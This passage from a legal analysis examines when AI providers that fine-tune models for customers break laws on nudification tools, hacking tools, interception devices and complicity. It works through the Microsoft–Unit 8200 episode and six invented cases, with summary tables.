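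Counts of public sites also miss private sharing. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 Americans who adapt image models as a hobby, mostly to draw things like anime characters. Twelve shared models on private servers on the chat service Discord. Many were unsure how to divide responsibility between themselves and the companies that built the base models.

### Nudification tools

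A nudification tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked one. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. Here Parliament did specify whose view counts. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the defendant had made or supplied the thing for that use, so a provider can't escape liability by testifying that it had something else in mind.

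The provider has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. An app for consenting couples therefore needs to actually check for consent. An add-on file that imitates an actress is probably lawful if nothing about it suggests nudity. A file is probably unlawful if its description advertises sexual training images, as one in the Oxford study did.

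Under both British offences, a website that stores users' uploads is exempt from liability if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. This protects a site like Civitai, but not a provider whose own engineers did the fine-tuning. It is less clear whether self-service fine-tuning qualifies, because the exemption covers information "provided by a user" and the user provides only the photographs.

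The EU added its own ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids supplying AI systems that make child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

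A provider can therefore break EU law through neglect. Suppose its engineers fine-tune an image model to show a shop's customers in new clothes, and the training weakens the model's refusals. Harmless training had this effect on many of the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested. If the shop's customers can then easily use the model to undress people in photographs, the provider may be in breach even though neither it nor the shop wanted such pictures. The fine can reach €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more.

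The phrase "significant technical modification" matters to companies that release image models for anyone to download, because the regulation doesn't define "significant" and an add-on file that takes little effort to attach can change the output completely. If significance is measured by effort, the company may have to guard against add-ons made by strangers, but if it is measured by the effect on the output, the company can probably blame whoever made the file. The ban may not cover that person either, because it applies to AI systems, and a file that does nothing by itself probably isn't one. A website that runs the file for its visitors clearly offers an AI system.

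*EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that in the ban's first days the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis could reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites from at least two EU countries. Eight of the ten sites removed clothing from a test picture, and the only safeguard was a box to tick confirming consent. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Two days is too short to judge a ban, and anonymous sites are its hardest targets. A provider with an office, a contract and named engineers is much easier to fine. However, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, points out that European companies can still export systems that the Act prohibits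 in the EU.

### Tools for hacking and fraud

Britain has had a similar law on hacking tools since the *Police and Justice Act 2006* added section 3A to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article "intending it to be used" to commit or assist a hacking offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. An article includes any program or data, so the section covers both whole models and add-on files. The maximum sentence is two years.

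The belief rule applies only to supplying a tool, not to making or adapting one. A provider that thinks there is a 60% chance that its customer will use a tailored model to break into computers probably commits no offence while its engineers tailor the model, but commits one when it delivers the model. An American court applying Hand's purpose rule would acquit the same provider of aiding the break-in.

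The section can reach suppliers who do no hacking themselves. In 2018 a London court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years for computer misuse and money laundering. He had sold programs that disguised malicious software and run a website where hackers could check whether antivirus scanners would detect their malware. An engineer who retrains a model until the malicious code it writes gets past those scanners provides much the same service.

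Under England's Fraud Act 2006, anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for use in fraud faces up to ten years in prison. The retirement club's manager knew what the letters were for, so English prosecutors could charge him even if the club never sent one.

### Bugging devices

American federal law has banned bugging equipment since 1968. Section 2512 of the criminal code, as printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets a maximum sentence of five years for making or selling a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. A device can have a substantial lawful use and still be primarily useful for bugging, so prosecutors can meet this test more easily than the one in *Cox*. Advertising an ordinary device for secret interception is also a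 crime.

The ban can cover software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly monitored calls and messages, and paid a $500,000 fine. But few AI models intercept anything. A model that transcribes telephone calls is useful to any call centre, and the interior ministry's model only ranks messages that the police have already collected. The risk to the provider arises if its engineers also build the part that secretly copies the messages, because the finished product may then be primarily useful for bugging. The section exempts contractors working for American federal, state and local governments, but not those working for foreign ones.

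### The Texas statute

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, requires much more proof of intent. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing, or helping to produce, child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, reads the same phrase elsewhere in the statute to mean that the harm must be the only reason for building the system. On that reading, a provider that sells a nudification model could argue that it also intended to make money. The state could answer, as Justice Alito might, that money was the provider's motive and the images were what it intended. But the ban would still be very hard to apply to a model that also makes ordinary portraits.

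The statute also forbids developing a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit a crime. This wouldn't cover the retirement club's model, because the letters persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, and the pensioners commit no crime by doing so. It would cover a model designed to recruit people to launder the proceeds.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the penalties are civil. A company first gets 60 days to fix the problem, and pays nothing if it does. If it doesn't, the penalty for a violation it could have fixed is $10,000 to $12,000, plus up to $40,000 for each further day. The penalty for a violation it couldn't have fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

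The table compares the laws for three things a provider might supply.

| Law | Model fine-tuned for the banned use | General model with loosened safeguards | Add-on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offence on child abuse images | Covered | Covered if the provider loosened them for that use | Covered |
| British offence on nudification tools | Covered | Covered if a reasonable person would see that use, unless the provider took all reasonable steps | Covered on the same conditions |
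| EU ban | Covered once it is part of a system | Covered if the images are foreseeable and the remaining safeguards inadequate | Doubtful, unless a site runs it for users |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Covered if the supplier intends hacking or believes it likely | Covered on the same conditions | Covered on the same conditions |
| US ban on interception devices | Covered only as part of a product built mainly for bugging | Hardly ever covered | Hardly ever covered |
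| Texas statute | Covered if the banned images are the sole aim | Almost never covered | Doubtful |

### Testers who need the same tools

The main objection to these laws is that honest people build the same tools. A security firm writes programs that break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the holes. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers made a test version as dangerous as they could. Someone may have to train an image model to generate abuse images to find out whether a few minutes' training is enough.

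Section 3A has no defence for security testers. They are safe from the rule on intent, but the rule on belief is a problem for anyone who publishes a testing tool, since some who download it will be criminals. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales recognises that a legitimate industry makes such tools. Prosecutors are told to consider whether the maker built the tool solely for crime and whether people widely use it for lawful purposes. This is sensible, but testers must still rely on a prosecutor's judgement.

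The new British offences have defences for people acting to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence services and for people working with Ofcom, the communications regulator, but the defendant must prove them. Ministers thought companies testing their own models needed firmer protection, because testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, as the government explained in the Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Hanson (2025) added in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The Act therefore lets the government authorise particular organisations to test models under strict conditions.

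EU legislators took a looser approach. The recitals, which explain the ban but aren't part of its operative text, allow testers to check whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits it. Companies may also develop a model's technical abilities, as long as they don't supply it without safeguards. The AI Act as a whole exempts systems built solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Texas, a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, and pays no civil penalty for a system it hasn't deployed. The American interception law exempts telephone and internet companies acting in the normal course of business, but not independent researchers, who must argue that their device is mainly useful for something other than interception.

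Requiring permission for testing is reasonable for abuse images, because few people need to run such tests, the output is itself illegal, and offenders caught with a generator could otherwise claim to be researchers. It would be a bad rule for hacking tools, because thousands of testers use them daily and criminals wouldn't apply for permission. Nudification lies between the two, and some testing there needs no permission. Shultz and Mantzarlis, for example, exposed the sites by uploading an AI-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist, without making a nude image of a real person.

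## Deciding a request: six worked cases

When a customer asks a provider to tailor a model, the law of complicity, export controls and the bans on criminal tools all apply at once. The provider has to decide what to do, often within days and before it has all the facts. Asking questions in a fixed order helps, because the early answers determine which laws matter.

### The procedure

The provider should begin by writing down what its engineers will do and who will be able to switch the model off. One page is enough, but the provider should review it whenever the work changes. A contract to translate documents can grow over two years into one to transcribe telephone calls, and each addition may look too small to need a fresh decision.

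Next, the provider asks what the model is for, who will operate it, and what happens to the people it writes to or ranks. Customers often answer with a signed promise to obey the law, which is weak evidence. Suppose two independent warning signs have made it 80% likely that a customer is malicious, as in the earlier example. If 95% of honest customers and 90% of malicious ones would sign such a promise, a signature lowers the probability only to 79%, whereas a genuine letter from a regulator lowers it to 29%. The promise is still worth having because it lets the provider end the contract if the customer breaks it.

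Then the provider collects the warning signs that its own staff have noticed. Sales staff may know the customer best, but they have a reason to keep quiet, because their pay may depend on the deal. One reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on it should hear from sales, engineering, accounts and support. Once the model is running, the logs are the best source, and often nobody reads them. If 2% of a customer's conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads just 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and one who reads 200 has a 98% chance.

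The provider has to check licences and banned tools before its engineers start, because it can break the rules on helping military intelligence in the first hour of work. The usual mistake is to check only the firm that signed the contract when the real user is one of that firm's clients.

Finally, the provider accepts the work, refuses it or accepts it with limits. It can host the model instead of handing over the weights, log its use, cap its volume and set an end date, but these limits fail if they exist only in the contract and nobody tests them. The provider can also stop serving the customer after delivery, though this fails if nobody below the chief executive is allowed to cut off a large customer.

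### What AI companies check

According to OpenAI's 2025 instructions for self-service fine-tuning, its systems automatically screened the customer's training examples for harmful content, then tested the finished model and blocked it if it gave too many harmful answers. The second check is more useful, since even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But a customer who wanted a model to write fraudulent business letters could pass both checks by training it on polite, legitimate ones.

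Anthropic changed its customer rules in September 2025 to exclude companies more than half owned by firms based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. That helps with export controls, but it wouldn't exclude an American fraudster.

When a company writes special terms for a government, the limits in those terms protect people only if the company is willing to lose the customer over them. Anthropic has published exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence but keep its bans on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

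Microsoft says it has mostly treated Israel's defence ministry like any other customer. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry must follow the standard terms, which require human oversight of AI and forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft went beyond its usual contract to give emergency help with rescuing hostages. It approved some of the government's requests and refused others, so it could judge requests individually when it wanted to.

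### What the law asks of a helper who stops

A provider that stops helping as soon as it learns of a customer's crime doesn't need a special defence, because it never helped with a guilty mind. Someone who knowingly helped and later decided to stop does need one, and courts require more than that decision.

In 2007 Paul Formella, a high-school student in New Hampshire, agreed to be a lookout while other students stole mathematics exams from the third floor of their school. He looked around the second floor, decided with his friends that what they were doing was wrong, and left the building without telling the thieves. He waited in the car park for five or ten minutes until they came out with the exams, and they all shared the questions. Justice Galway (2008) upheld his conviction in *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella*.

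New Hampshire's statute follows the Model Penal Code. A helper escapes liability if he ends his part before the crime and "wholly deprives it of effectiveness", warns the police in time, or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime. The judges held that Formella didn't have to succeed in stopping the thieves, but he should at least have told them he was withdrawing, early enough for them to reconsider. Justice Dalianis, who agreed with the result, cited the Code drafters' remark that someone who has supplied weapons must "get back the arms", since announcing his withdrawal isn't enough.

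A provider that hosts a tailored model can withdraw its help by switching the model off. A provider that has handed over the weights can't, so its best remaining option is to warn the police while they can still act. Neither step undoes crimes already committed. If a fraudster has robbed 300 of the 1,000 pensioners on his list, a provider that withdraws can avoid complicity only in crimes against the other 700.

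Some states also consider why the helper stopped. New York Laws' *40.10 Renunciation* (2015) requires him to have given up his criminal purpose voluntarily and made "a substantial effort to prevent" the crime. Under Connecticut General Statutes' *Section 53a-10* (2018), giving up is not voluntary if it was even partly motivated by circumstances that appeared later, such as a greater risk of getting caught. A guilty provider that stopped only when a journalist called would have trouble meeting these requirements in either state.

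English juries treat withdrawal as a matter of fact and degree, and may consider what kind of help the person gave, how close the crime was and what he did to withdraw, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*. Help can also lose its connection to the crime without any formal withdrawal if it has "faded to the point of mere background". That might be true of a model the customer has since retrained several times, but not of one that still writes the letters. Even a helper who withdraws in time may have committed a separate offence by giving the help.

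### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military in September 2025, in a case that shows how hard it can be to stop in time. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the investigation, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build a customised, separate area within Azure, the company's cloud service.

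The tailoring greatly increased the number of calls the unit could store. The unit had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers, and with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped plan air strikes in Gaza, while other sources said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

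Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. The unit had told the company it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top-secret material. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the data were, but heard that the unit was storing audio files too large for its own servers. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft replied that the work was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it hadn't known of the surveillance.

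Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It admitted that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own computers. The Guardian published its own findings on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate them. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

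In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story in its own business records, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The company must have held much of the same information in May. The first review may have missed it because nobody had yet described a particular project to look for. Microsoft also refused to open the customer's files, to protect privacy, so it couldn't check the recordings. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company couldn't reach.

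Microsoft suspended the services seven weeks after the article, by which time the recordings were gone. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The New Arab reported that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would keep the surveillance off the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft had told the customer it was withdrawing but had not undone the help it had already given.

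None of this makes Microsoft an accomplice. Recording calls, even millions of them, is not usually an international crime. Prosecutors would have to connect the recordings to unlawful air strikes and show that particular employees knew of them. The employees most likely to have known were in Israel, and Microsoft later examined whether its subsidiary there had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head and several other managers left, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

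Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, and further reviews when the work or the political situation changes. It also opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. Its promise to look again at staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments may matter most, because a government can forbid such employees to tell headquarters what they have learned.

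The new channel deals with a real weakness. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* points out that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism rather than internal criticism or whistle-blowing, although employees had been protesting for months. But Microsoft has announced no way to check what a government stores with it, so it may depend on journalists next time too.

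### Case 1: phishing after self-service fine-tuning

This case and the five that follow are invented. In each, the purpose rule is Learned Hand's and the knowledge rule is roughly England's.

A customer calling itself a parcel company uploads 2,000 delivery notices and pays $400 to fine-tune a model on them. The provider's automatic checks pass both the data and the finished model. Six weeks later the customer starts phishing, sending 4,000 fake notices a day that ask for card details. A bank sends the provider copies of the messages and the name of the account. Staff confirm the fraud and shut the model down two days later.

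The provider gave real help by training and hosting the model, but nobody there knew about the fraud until the bank's report arrived, so neither rule makes it an accomplice. Export rules don't restrict help with delivery notices unless the customer is in a sanctioned country or on a government blacklist. England's ban on tools for fraud requires knowledge, which the provider didn't have.

The verdict would change if staff had read the bank's report and left the model running because the customer paid its bills. If one recipient in 1,000 falls for the message, four people lose money each day, so eight lost money during the two days of checking and 120 would lose it during a month of inaction. Under a knowledge rule, the provider would be an accomplice to the frauds that followed the decision to leave the model running. A purpose rule might still protect the provider, because it sold the fraudster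 the same service as everyone else.

### Case 2: a security firm that attacks strangers

A firm that tests companies' defences by breaking into their networks asks a provider to stop its model from refusing to write attack code. The provider confirms that the firm is registered, calls three of its clients and switches off a filter for that account. The contract allows attacks only on networks whose owners have agreed, and the firm supplies a list of them. In March an engineer investigating a fault reads the logs and finds attacks on 240 addresses. Fourteen are not on the list, and nine of those belong to a hospital.

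These addresses don't prove a crime, because firms take on clients faster than they update their lists. The provider should switch the filter back on and ask for the hospital's written permission. Suppose instead that the firm says the paperwork is on its way. The sales manager correctly suspects that the hospital never agreed, but he is afraid of losing the account and tells the engineer to leave the filter off.

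Under a purpose rule, he is probably not guilty of helping with the attacks, because honest testers want the same unlocked model and he gains nothing from the harm to the hospital. Under a knowledge rule, the result depends on how sure he was, and refusing to wait for the paperwork would count against him. Britain's law on hacking tools is the greater danger, because a court could well find that by leaving the filter off he supplied a tool he believed was likely to be used for hacking. American export rules also require a licence to send some hacking software to some countries, even if the buyer is honest.

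If the attack shuts down the hospital's systems and a patient dies, prosecutors might try to charge the provider with causing the death. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), a Californian case about a woman who kept walking two powerful dogs unmuzzled after about 30 incidents and repeated warnings, until they killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that knowingly endangering someone's life can be enough for second-degree murder. According to Just Security, a developer who ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm could also face charges. One engineer's discovery is much less warning than Knoller had, but the provider would be closer to her position if it found the same thing in April and May.

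A letter from the hospital agreeing to the test, dated before the attacks, would clear everybody.

### Case 3: an app that undresses people in photographs

An app company asks the provider's engineers to train an add-on file that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The company supplies 3,000 pairs of pictures of adult models who agreed to take part. It says the app is for couples and that users will tick a box to confirm that the person in the photograph consents.

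The provider should refuse. Britain's ban on nudification tools applies as soon as the engineers make the file, because any reasonable person would see what it is for. The EU's ban applies once the file is part of an app on sale there. The human models' consent doesn't help, because they are not the people users will undress. A tick box is not a serious check that those people have consented.

The provider would be harder to convict as an accomplice when a user makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it. Under a purpose rule, prosecutors would say that the tool has hardly any honest use, and the provider would point to the couples and to its flat fee. Under a knowledge rule, prosecutors would struggle because the provider expects many such crimes but doesn't know of any particular one. German judges would probably acquit it of assistance for that reason, as they did the Cyberbunker hosts,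 but English prosecutors could still use the Serious Crime Act. Export rules are irrelevant unless the customer itself is under sanctions.

A real consent check would change the answer. The app might accept only a photograph taken on the spot, of a person who has just shown an identity document proving they are an adult. The provider could then rely on the British defence of taking all reasonable steps. The provider would have to host the file itself, because anyone with a copy could skip the check.

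### Case 4: a classifier for a police force

A foreign police force asks for a model that sorts two million messages into 12 categories. The contract's stated purpose is community safety. The police supply 5,000 messages that their officers have already labelled. When the engineers translate the labels, they find that one means membership of a banned religious movement. Human rights groups have reported for years that these police torture the movement's members.

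The engineers learn more from the labels than from the contract. The labels are also likely to be the best evidence if the case reaches court. An engineer who has translated the label and read the reports can't later say she thought the project was about burglary.

If the provider does the work and the police torture people the model picked out, the provider is an accomplice under a knowledge rule. The outcome under a purpose rule is uncertain, because American judges have disagreed about whether such customised work proves purpose. The American ban on helping military intelligence doesn't cover police forces, though a European provider may have to report the sale to its government first. The bans on criminal tools don't apply unless the engineers also build the part that secretly intercepts the messages.

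The Supreme Court's ruling for Cisco wouldn't protect the engineer from a prosecutor in Paris, because it concerned only lawsuits by victims.

The provider could offer to train the model on the other 11 categories. That is a poor compromise if the police receive the weights, because 5,000 labelled messages are probably more than enough for them to add the missing category themselves.

Legal complicity depends on what happens to the people the model identifies. If the police only refused them permits to hire public halls, the provider would be helping with religious discrimination. That is a good reason to turn down the contract, but it is usually not an international crime, so the engineers would not be accomplices to one.

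### Case 5: a laboratory with a military customer

An American provider sends two engineers to help a Chinese AI laboratory train its models more cheaply. The contract runs for six months, and the provider's checks on the laboratory find only civilian customers. At the start of the fourth month, a newspaper publishes procurement records showing that an army signals-intelligence bureau is one of the laboratory's 40 customers. The provider's sales manager reads the article, tells nobody, and lets the engineers finish.

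For the first three months the provider complied with export rules, because nobody there knew of the bureau. Once the manager knew about it, the provider needed a licence, because a court would very probably treat his knowledge as the provider's. The bureau is only one of 40 customers, but the engineers are improving a model that all 40 use, so their work will almost certainly be of some use to the bureau, and that is enough for a breach. Whether the breach is also a crime depends on whether the manager knew that carrying on was unlawful. The two engineers, who never heard about the article, have probably done nothing wrong.

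No rule on complicity applies, because nobody has identified a crime that the bureau committed with the model. Spying on foreigners is normally legal in the country that does it. The bans on criminal tools don't apply either.

On the day he read the article, the manager should have stopped the work and asked the company's lawyers about a licence, which the government would probably have refused. If the army's buyer had been a hospital, the engineers' work would not have needed a licence under the rule on military intelligence, although sending hardware could still have needed one.

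### Case 6: a model inside another company's targeting system

An American company spends four weeks fine-tuning one of its AI models for a defence contractor, training it to summarise drone pilots' reports. The contractor builds the model into a targeting system for an allied army abroad and supports the system on the army's bases. Ten months later, the army bombs a clinic and kills 30 people.

If the officers believed the clinic was an ammunition store, there was probably no war crime, and neither company is an accomplice. But suppose investigators find that the commander knew it was a clinic and had bombed two others in the same way, and that the contractor's staff had read the reports on those attacks and kept adjusting the system for him. The staff would then be at serious risk under a knowledge rule, while under a purpose rule prosecutors would need evidence that the staff wanted the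 attacks to succeed.

The model's builder knew that it was helping with targeting but not that the army was attacking clinics, so it is not an accomplice under either rule. Just Security calls a firm in the contractor's position an integrator, and notes that integrators have more control over how a model behaves for end users and can see how those users work with it. The builder may not see any of that use if the model runs on the army's own computers. No ban on criminal tools applies. But the builder probably needed the State Department's approval, because this fine-tuning is likely a defence service.

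A single support ticket could change the builder's position. Suppose the contractor had complained that the summaries were too long and asked the builder's engineers to leave out medical markings on buildings, such as a red cross on a roof. An engineer who did this after reading about the earlier attacks would have helped hide the clinics from anyone who might have objected. That would be strong evidence of knowledge and some evidence of purpose. The builder could reasonably accept the original contract, but it should require the contractor to report every strike on a protected site and should keep the right to withdraw the model.

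The table gives the verdict on the provider, or on the model's builder in the last case, if it did the work as described.

| Case | Best decision | Purpose rule | Knowledge rule | Export rules | Tool bans | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing after self-service fine-tuning | Accept, then stop when the bank reports the fraud | Not guilty | Not guilty | No breach | No breach | Staff read the report and left the model running |
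| 2. Security firm attacking a hospital | Accept with limits, then restore the filter | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the manager was sure enough | Licence needed for some hacking software | Probable breach in Britain | The hospital had agreed to the test |
| 3. App that undresses people | Refuse | Uncertain | Possibly guilty in England, probably not in Germany | No breach | Breach in Britain, and in the EU once the app is on sale | The app really checks consent |
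| 4. Classifier for a police force | Refuse | Uncertain | Guilty if torture follows | No American licence needed; a European provider may have to report the sale | No breach | The police only refuse permits |
| 5. Laboratory with a military customer | Accept, then stop when the article appears | Not guilty | Not guilty | Breach from the fourth month | No breach | The army's buyer was a hospital |
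| 6. Model in a targeting system | Accept with limits | Not guilty | Not guilty | State Department approval probably needed | No breach | Engineers agreed to leave out medical markings |
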